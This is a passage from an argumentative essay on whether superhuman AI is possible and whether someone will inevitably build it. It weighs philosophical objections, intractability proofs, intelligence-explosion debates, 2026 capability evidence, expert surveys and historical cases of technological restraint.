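### Arguments that it is impossible

The oldest serious argument that superhuman machine intelligence is impossible comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence the system cannot prove. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas pointed out that a theorem-proving computer is such a system. He argued that no machine can equal the human mind, because a human can see that the system's Gödel sentence is true. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) and proposed that the brain relies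 on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

The standard reply is that Lucas overestimated what humans can see to be true. Gödel's theorem shows that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove this conditional as well as a human can. To assert the sentence itself, the human has to know that the system is consistent. Nobody could know that about a system complicated enough to model a human mind, and human minds may well not be consistent. Chalmers added that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so if it uses special quantum processes, engineers could build artificial devices that use them too.

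Even if Lucas was right, he found one kind of sentence that a given machine cannot prove. A machine could have that limitation and still far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including nearly all mathematics.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person's answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right, but premise 1 does not require him to be wrong, because his thought experiment assumes that the answers are good. Chalmers therefore measured intelligence purely by behavior. A better weapon or chip would give the same advantage in a war whether or not the machine that designed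 it understood it.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that machines could achieve superhuman performance. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, like the weather but much harder to model. Such a system keeps changing its own parts and behavior, has no fixed boundary with its surroundings, and never settles into a pattern that would let us predict its future from its past. They argue that no mathematical model can describe it adequately, and that because computers can run only mathematical models, no computer can have general intelligence.

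Building a machine that is as good as a brain at some task does not require predicting the brain, just as aircraft designers did not have to predict the movements of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith may therefore be right that nobody will ever predict in detail what a particular brain will do next, without this ruling out such a machine. Engineers also do not need to write down the model themselves, because a learning algorithm can find one that works without anyone understanding it fully. The comparison with weather does little to support their argument either, since forecasts are useful and keep improving even though the atmosphere is chaotic. In a book published a few months before ChatGPT came out, Landgrebe and Smith also concluded that machines would not master human language. They could answer that a chatbot's fluency is not mastery, but then they need to name something a machine will be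 unable to do, and fluent conversation used to be the obvious candidate.

### The intractability proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a more precise claim. They say they have formally proved that creating human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. The Dutch magazine Computable reported the result as showing that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI by machine learning.

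Their theorem concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw examples of situations paired with human behavior, and she must find a program, below a set length, that picks a suitable behavior more often than chance. Her probability of success and the program's advantage over chance can both be small. They only have to be "non-negligible", which means that as the size n of the problem grows, they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

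The proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could do this task could also solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is to decide from pairs of inputs and outputs whether a short, efficient program predicts every output correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. An efficient learning method that always found a good predictor when there was one would solve this problem, so no such method can exist, on the usual assumptions about which problems are hard.

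Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof, which uses the letter D for two different things. In the description of the task, D is the pattern of human behavior in human situations. In the proof, D is any pattern that a computer can sample efficiently, including the output of a cryptographic scrambling function designed to look random. A method that learns human behavior doesn't need to work on scrambled data, because human behavior is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess.

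Guerzhoy also showed that the proof would rule out things machines have already learned to do. No step of the mathematics changes if we replace "human behavior" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection, so learning to label those photographs should also be intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

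Guerzhoy did not claim to have shown that human-level AI is possible, and someone may yet find a better proof against it. Such a proof would have to describe human behavior mathematically and show that this behavior in particular is hard to learn, which nobody knows how to do. It would also apply only to machines that learn from examples of human behavior, not to an emulated brain.

van Rooij and colleagues describe the AI systems that people can build in the near future as "decoys", which seem to think as humans do but don't. As a warning to psychologists who want to learn about the mind from chatbots, this may be good advice. For the purposes of premise 1, a decoy that does the work is enough.

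### An explosion is a further claim

Many people who say they doubt superintelligence actually doubt the intelligence explosion. The most thorough philosophical critic is Thorstad (2024). In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, arguing that its defenders have not justified the growth rates they assume.

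One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another reason is bottlenecks, since if only some parts of a project speed up, the slow parts soon determine its pace. He also cites physical limits, and large increases in computing power that produced much smaller increases in what computers could do.

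Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those gains multiply out to only about 21 percent, however many generations follow. He replied that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only a short stretch of the scale, so we can infer little from it about machines a thousand times further along.

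A better reply is that diminishing returns slow progress only if they are steep enough. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose also that AI does the research, and that each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research done per year. Then each doubling takes only three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take less than four years. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, progress slows down, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. The threshold is twice as much research, at which every doubling takes the same time.

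Thorstad's dispute with Nick Bostrom depends on the same number. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom modeled the speed at which a system improves as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement: dI/dt = O/R. If intelligence I doubles every eighteen months under constant effort O, then R must be falling in proportion to 1/I. Once the system supplies its own effort, O rises with I, the speed of improvement is proportional to I², and I reaches infinity in a finite time. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum digest of his paper, Thorstad answers that computing power doubled every eighteen months, but intelligence did not. The returns from computing power diminished, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising. Even if recalcitrance had stayed constant, a self-improving system would grow at a steady exponential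 rate, without an explosion.

Defenders can also make a weaker claim. *rebooting the singularity*, a reply to the philosophical critics, describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that technology will progress rapidly for a period once AI can contribute to AI research. This is much easier to defend than infinite growth, or even growth by "orders of magnitude".

There is now some evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the work at Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the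 speedup to AI's help and saw no obvious bottleneck to further speedup over the next year. But the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

A factor of two is a real acceleration but compatible with almost any view about an intelligence explosion. Bottlenecks could still limit progress later. If AI made 90 percent of research work a hundred times faster and left the other 10 percent unchanged, research overall would be only about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to ten. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects something like this. He accepts that AI is improving AI, and foresaw a year or more of rapid progress, but denies that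 this leads to a fast takeoff.

Premise 1 can still be true even if Lambert and Thorstad are right, because superhuman machine intelligence is a level of ability and an explosion is only one way to reach it. Chess programs became far better than any human over several decades of ordinary work, without redesigning themselves. If AI's ability in every other intellectual field rose at a steady rate, with people doing the research throughout, it would also pass the best humans eventually. An explosion would make this happen faster, leaving people less time to react, and could give whoever got there first a much larger lead, so it matters a great deal to the later premises.

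### The evidence of late 2026

Machines already do some intellectual work better than the best humans, most clearly in mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as *Live Science* reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes where OpenAI got the method. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Computers have checked all three results.

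This refutes the view that machines can only do routine mathematics and that original proofs require insight they lack. It does not refute Lucas and Penrose, who were arguing about Gödel sentences, but it removes much of the appeal their conclusion drew from the impression that human mathematicians were doing something no program could do. It is also hard to reconcile with the remark in Chalmers, reasonable in 2010, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Newport's objection that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or whether it can exist is weaker than it was, though he is still right that there is no known method.

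The figures for AI research itself are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to agents. According to The Rundown AI, agents working without human intervention completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their completion rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, which is higher than their March rate on the shorter tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed.

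The agents' results also varied widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex inference coding, the programming needed to run finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. They said humans had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor.

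Machines can prove the Unique Games Conjecture but fail at half of the jobs that take a researcher an afternoon, probably in part because proofs are easier to check. A computer can check a formal proof, so a company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Failed attempts waste only electricity. In ordinary research, by contrast, nobody can tell immediately whether an experiment was worth running. Even in mathematics, people had to do some of the checking. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the day after releasing them, because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

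Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR found something similar in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

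Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from METR's tests to estimate the length of task that models should be able to finish 80 percent of the time. He finds that this estimate is 33 times the length shown in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the length shown in Google's, and that the gap is growing. If so, anyone who forecasts superintelligence by extending the benchmark curve will probably predict it too early.

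In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) answers that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and is improving quickly at those too. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer. He expects that four more years of existing trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many of them.

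Todd has the stronger argument on premise 1. A gap between two kinds of task, even a growing one, does not show that machines can never do the harder kind. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. Their evidence counts against a particular date, and against assuming that skill at proofs will turn into good judgment about which research to do. That last point is Chalmers's correlation obstacle, which remains open. Searle's question about understanding also remains open, and no list of solved problems could settle it.

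### What surveys say about "never"

Very few AI researchers say that human-level machines are impossible, but the surveys were not designed to count them. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom came closest, in a 2012–13 survey published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked experts by what year the chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Respondents could also tick "never". Of the 170 who replied, 1.2 percent ticked it for the 10 percent chance, 4.1 percent for the 50 percent chance and 16.5 percent for the 90 percent chance.

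The one expert in six who ticked "never" for 90 percent may still think the machine is likely. Someone who gives it an 85 percent chance of arriving eventually should also tick "never", because in that person's view the probability never reaches 90 percent. The figure closest to outright disbelief is the 1.2 percent, or two people. The sample was not neutral, since some respondents had attended a conference on human-level AI.

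Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. This assumption rules out many of Chalmers's defeaters, so a respondent who expected a nuclear war in 2030 could still truthfully answer "2040".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, used a similar assumption. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view and were reacting to the wording.

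In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general AI. A respondent could think this and still expect somebody to find a better approach next year, but newspapers sometimes treat this kind of result as doubt about human-level AI in general.

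The experts' dates also need some caution, because forecasters have lately underestimated progress as well as overestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate was already about 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

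In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to assume that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before the end of the century, and to predict when. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of past predictions) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn.

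Nobody could answer "never" to that question. Suppose one expert is 98 percent sure that such AI will arrive this century and another thinks the chance is only 40 percent. Both could give 2050 as their median date, assuming it arrives. The first would then put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 49 percent, and the second at 20 percent. The headline "experts expect superhuman AI by 2050" would be wrong about both, since each puts the chance below 50 percent.

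## Whether what can be built gets built

Premise 2 is that if superhuman machine intelligence is possible, someone will build it, whatever others decide. It usually rests on a general rule that someone builds any technology people can build. Altman's version, "technology happens because it is possible", is a deliberate paraphrase of Robert Oppenheimer, as Obsolete points out. But Oppenheimer, who ran the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, was talking about science. He said that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. This is easier to believe than Altman's version, because only one person has to succeed for a discovery to be made, and nobody can undo it. Building a machine also takes money, staff and permission, so people can know how to build one and never do it.

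### Simultaneous invention

Many inventions have had several independent inventors. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

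In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases of the same discovery being made independently by more than one scientist, which he called multiples. The psychologist Dean Simonton later searched by hand for a decade and found 1,434 (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025, *Is Science Inevitable?*), though Kelly (2010) gives his total as 1,546. Merton proposed that all discoveries are potential multiples, so that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). Many discoveries seem to have had one discoverer only because the others heard the news and stopped. The chemist Henry Cavendish provided a natural test of this idea, since he left many of his discoveries unpublished and other scientists made them again (*Classics in Historiography of Science*).

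All these lists leave out whatever nobody invented. Ogburn and Thomas's examples were "collected from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics" and several other fields, in a phrase quoted in *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), and such histories don't cover discoveries that nobody made. The lists show that many successful inventions were made independently by more than one person, but they can't show how many possible inventions were never made.

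A model by the historian Derek de Solla Price gives some idea of how many there might be. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples. With an average of one hand per apple, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting chance events, predicts that 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 three and 15 four. That is close to Merton's list, which had 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. But the formula also predicts that 368 apples, more than a third, will have no hand on them. The men can reach again, and after five rounds fewer than 1 percent of the apples would be left, but only if they keep reaching into every part of the tree.

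In practice, the hands crowd around some of the apples. Li and colleagues examined 12,564 influential papers that had each displaced their main source, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the older one. They counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same source. For example, papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both displaced one by Kurt Gödel. Some sources had far more successors than would be expected under a Poisson distribution, and Merton's and Simonton's lists showed the same pattern. Crowding leaves more apples unpicked. If half the apples attract 1.9 hands on average and the other half attract 0.1, the overall average is still one, but 53 percent of the apples are left instead of 37 percent.

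Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, although funding and collaboration shape how and when they happen. Their data do not support a conclusion that strong. Two papers can displace the same source without making the same discovery, and the data include only papers that were written, so they leave out any discoveries that were possible but never made.

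In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) was more careful about inevitability than many people who cite him, writing that it holds only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders supported only one or two groups working on a problem, its solution could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

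Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects measured rates. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that rivals beat about 2.5 percent of research projects to publication. In structural biology between 1999 and 2017, separate teams worked out the same or closely related structures for 2.9 percent of proteins. The rate for American patents is at most about 0.02 percent. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing an idea each year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. Most ideas are therefore not inevitable within the time that matters to a government or a company.

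Important ideas attract more researchers, provided that people can see in advance that they will be important. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. An idea with a 10 percent chance of discovery each year has an 88 percent chance of being discovered within twenty years. Clancy concludes that the main ideas in human knowledge are fairly robust to chance, but that the minor ones are not.

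Superintelligence is about as obvious a goal as there could be, so if one laboratory failed to find a method it required, another would probably find it soon. But this assumes that the other laboratories are still looking, so it gives no reason to think that superintelligence would arrive if all of them agreed to stop. The argument is also about finding ideas, not paying to build them. Bell and Gray could each build a telephone in a workshop, whereas advancing the frontier of AI costs hundreds of billions of dollars, by Borretti's estimate.

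### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) has proposed a version of the rule that covers building as well as discovery, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work more or less comes to an end, people will gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Basic capabilities are the things technology lets people do, as opposed to particular machines for doing them.

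The conjecture does not include a date. Bostrom allows that funding one kind of research over another could bring some capabilities sooner, and that people might obtain a capability and never use it. He also says the conjecture could be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop however long people tried, or if people never developed a technology they could have, even though science as a whole continued. Opponents of superintelligence hope for the second outcome, so quoting the conjecture to them only restates the disagreement.

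Bostrom argues against them that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as everything around it improves, until even a tiny effort is enough. Suppose that a superintelligence would cost $100 billion to build today and that the cost halves every year. In ten years it would cost about $100 million, which thousands of organizations could afford. A ban would have to become stricter each year to stay equally effective. This is a good reason to doubt that people could prevent superintelligence forever by restraining a few companies, but not to doubt that they could prevent it for a decade. The cost of a banned technology may also fall more slowly if the ban covers the research that makes it cheaper.

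### Selection by competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, that could make the rule true. Groups that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to outgrow their rivals, conquer them or inspire them to copy, while groups that refuse tend to lose trade, territory or independence. A village can reject the plow, for example, but after a few centuries the people who farm that valley will have plows, possibly because farmers who used plows displaced the villagers.

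This is a kind of technological determinism, but the driving force is competition between groups of people, and Dafoe limits the claim to certain conditions. The most important is the scale of analysis. Technology can follow a fairly fixed path across whole civilizations over centuries, even though someone who studies one laboratory for ten years sees people arguing and changing their minds. The other condition is military or economic competition strong enough to harm groups that choose differently.

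Japan once cut back a technology it already knew how to build. According to Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Japanese gunsmiths were making excellent firearms in large numbers by the late sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had unified the country and had no close rival to fear, then restricted gunmaking, and it dwindled for more than two hundred years. Historians dispute how complete the decline was, since many farmers kept guns to protect their crops. The decline ended after American warships arrived in 1853. A determinist can point out that the guns came back, and an opponent can reply that two centuries is a long delay.

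Dafoe's mechanism applies only partly to superintelligence. Companies and states are competing hard over AI, and a company can fall behind in months, so selection could be much faster than it was among farmers. But selection favors a technology only if the groups that adopt it survive. If nobody can control a superintelligent machine, the first group to build one may gain nothing. Selection also requires a competitor who goes ahead when others abstain, and an agreement among all capable builders would remove that competitor for as long as it held.

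### What is left to choose

Even when a technology is bound to come, people may have a wide choice over its form. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Someone would probably have mechanized the tomato harvest eventually, but the machine didn't have to be one that so few farmers could afford. Winner thought that people have by far the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, because habits and investments soon make it hard to change.

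The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar argument about AI in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that companies can develop machines to replace workers or to make workers more useful, and that the choice depends largely on who has power and whose vision of the future persuades others. They point to renewable energy, which became cheap partly because governments chose to support it.

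These examples concern what kind of machine people build and when. They do not show that people can leave an important capability unused forever, since a tomato harvester for small farms would still be a tomato harvester. But for AI, the kind and the date may be most of what matters. A person can believe that some form of powerful AI was bound to come and still think that people could choose specialized tools over a general machine that acts on its own, or delay powerful AI from 2028 to 2045.

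In *War and Technology* (2016), the historian Alex Roland compares technology to an open door. An invention opens the door, but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that on this view people choose twice, first when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Jedlička adds that those who want to go through the door may hire others to open it. The comparison works well for most weapons but less well for a superintelligent machine, because its builders might not be able to keep it from acting.

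Forecasts that choice will make no difference also depend on a theory of history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about the future of AI are mostly about three questions, none of which the authors think science can settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, continue steadily or stall. Extrapolation has misled people on both sides. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts who prefers curves that level off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would stabilize at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent.

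Fisher and Severini underestimate how much evidence can show about AI's abilities. They cite Acemoglu's view that AI trained on human behavior will not do better than humans, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have made that view very hard to defend. But they are right that such evidence does not show whether people will choose to build more AI. They add that if superintelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

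### Technologies people have given up

If the general rule had no exceptions, nobody would ever have given up a valuable technology they could build. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed apparent exceptions, including human cloning, genetic engineering of humans, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and nuclear energy. Another is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators stopped human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

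Grace picked these as plausible examples of restraint, not as a random sample of valuable technologies. AI Impacts then began a series of case studies on "technological temptations", in which somebody had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back. The first ones, by Jeffrey Heninger, covered geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts looked for things that people did not pursue, so its selection has the opposite bias to that of Ogburn and Thomas, who collected only things that people invented. We can use such cases to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but not to estimate how often it happens.

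Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. Borretti says nuclear power is effectively illegal everywhere, but more than 400 reactors are running and China is building dozens more. Many countries have a smaller and more expensive nuclear industry than they could have had, but they still have nuclear power.

Human reproductive cloning is the longest-lasting clear case. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within a year, nineteen European countries had signed a protocol against cloning humans. Many other countries passed bans, and the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal law against it, although its drug regulator says anyone who wants to try needs its permission. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl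 but never produced evidence. Nobody has shown that a cloned human exists, almost thirty years after Dolly. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so human cloning is probably possible. But the technique fails in most attempts, often harms the animals, and would have few customers, so people gave up very little by not pursuing it.

**Heritable gene editing** means changing an embryo's genes in a way its descendants will inherit. It has more to offer than cloning, because it might prevent serious diseases and perhaps one day improve intelligence. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before people had settled the safety questions and reached broad agreement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the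 following year. Most scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey of policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited the practice, five of those with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it.

He Jiankui's experiment shows that one determined person can break such a norm. It also shows that the norm can survive being broken, since no rush of other edited babies followed. There is still pressure to edit embryos, however. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on it.

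**Biological weapons** are the clearest case of large-scale cheating. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and possession, took effect in 1975. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate and signed it, then greatly expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. The program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans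 had stopped.

This strongly supports the fear that a rival will sign a treaty and carry on in secret. But the United States did give up its biological weapons, and doing so did not hurt its military much, partly because its generals had never found them very useful. A country that gave up a weapon its enemies could use to dominate it would be in a much worse position.

**Nuclear weapons** have spread far less than people once expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. There are nine today. About thirty countries have explored building the weapons. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspections, promises of protection from allies, and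 sometimes sanctions or force limited the spread. Iraq and Libya violated the treaty and failed to get a bomb, but North Korea violated it, withdrew, and tested one in 2006.

Kennedy forecast what would happen unless efforts to stop the spread of the bomb succeeded, so the fact that it didn't happen does not show he was wrong. His forecast may have helped those efforts succeed. But the case is limited as evidence about premise 2, which requires only one builder. Restraint began after the United States and others had already built the bomb, and it kept the number of owners to nine instead of perhaps twenty-five.

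**Recombinant DNA** technology combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with it, for fear of creating dangerous bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, ending the pause after about seven months. American officials turned the rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that officials had not yet certified. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made with this technology.

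**Mirror-image bacteria** would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control them. They recommended that nobody try to make them unless strong evidence emerged that they were safe. Some of the 38 had been working toward mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who ended her project. No one is known to have gone against this advice in the two years since, but the scientists thought the bacteria were at least a decade away, so hardly anyone has yet been in a position to make them.

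**Missile defenses** belong on the list because only the United States and the Soviet Union could build them in 1972. That year, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. Each could check on the other by satellite. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and admitted the violation in 1989 after years of American complaints. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defenses against smaller powers.

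### How superhuman AI compares

| Technology | Expected profit | Military value | Capable builders | Ease of detection | Does the harm fall on the builder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | None | Many laboratories, in principle | Hard before birth | No, on the child and the mother |
| Heritable gene editing | Moderate, perhaps large later | Little so far | Many laboratories | Hard unless someone announces it | No, on the child and descendants |
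| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Dozens of states | Hard, since vaccine makers use similar equipment | Partly, if a disease spreads back |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Very high | Dozens of states | Fairly easy | Mainly through retaliation |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Unclear, later very large | Some | Dozens of laboratories, soon many more | Hard | Partly, on laboratory staff first |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Small | Low | None yet | Hard | Yes, along with everyone else |
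| Missile defenses in 1972 | Only for contractors | High but disputed | Two states | Easy | No, but a rival may build more missiles |
| Superhuman AI | Very high | Very high | A few companies in two countries | Large computing sites are visible, new methods are not | Yes if nobody can control it, perhaps not otherwise |

None of the earlier technologies combined a very large expected profit with very high military value. This is discouraging for people who hope to prevent superintelligence, especially since these cases were chosen as examples of restraint. People had good reason to look for an enormously profitable and militarily decisive technology that every capable builder gave up, but they have not found a clear example. Scientists did pause work on recombinant DNA, which turned out to be very profitable, but only for seven months.

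The number of builders gives more reason to expect restraint. Thousands of people could try to edit an embryo, so it is impressive that so few have. Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, so in this respect AI looks more like missile defense. Bostrom's argument about falling costs suggests that this may not last.

The last column may matter most. The biologists who stopped work on mirror bacteria believed success would endanger them and everyone they knew, whereas Soviet officials expected their weapons to harm other people. Many AI developers say superintelligence could kill everyone, including themselves, but they continue to work on it. They presumably think they have a good chance of controlling it, and they have far more to gain than Adamala did. If they came to think control was very unlikely, they would see little profit or military value in a machine that would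 probably kill them. People's willingness to stop may therefore depend on whether they agree about the danger, and so far they do not.

### Delay and permanent abandonment

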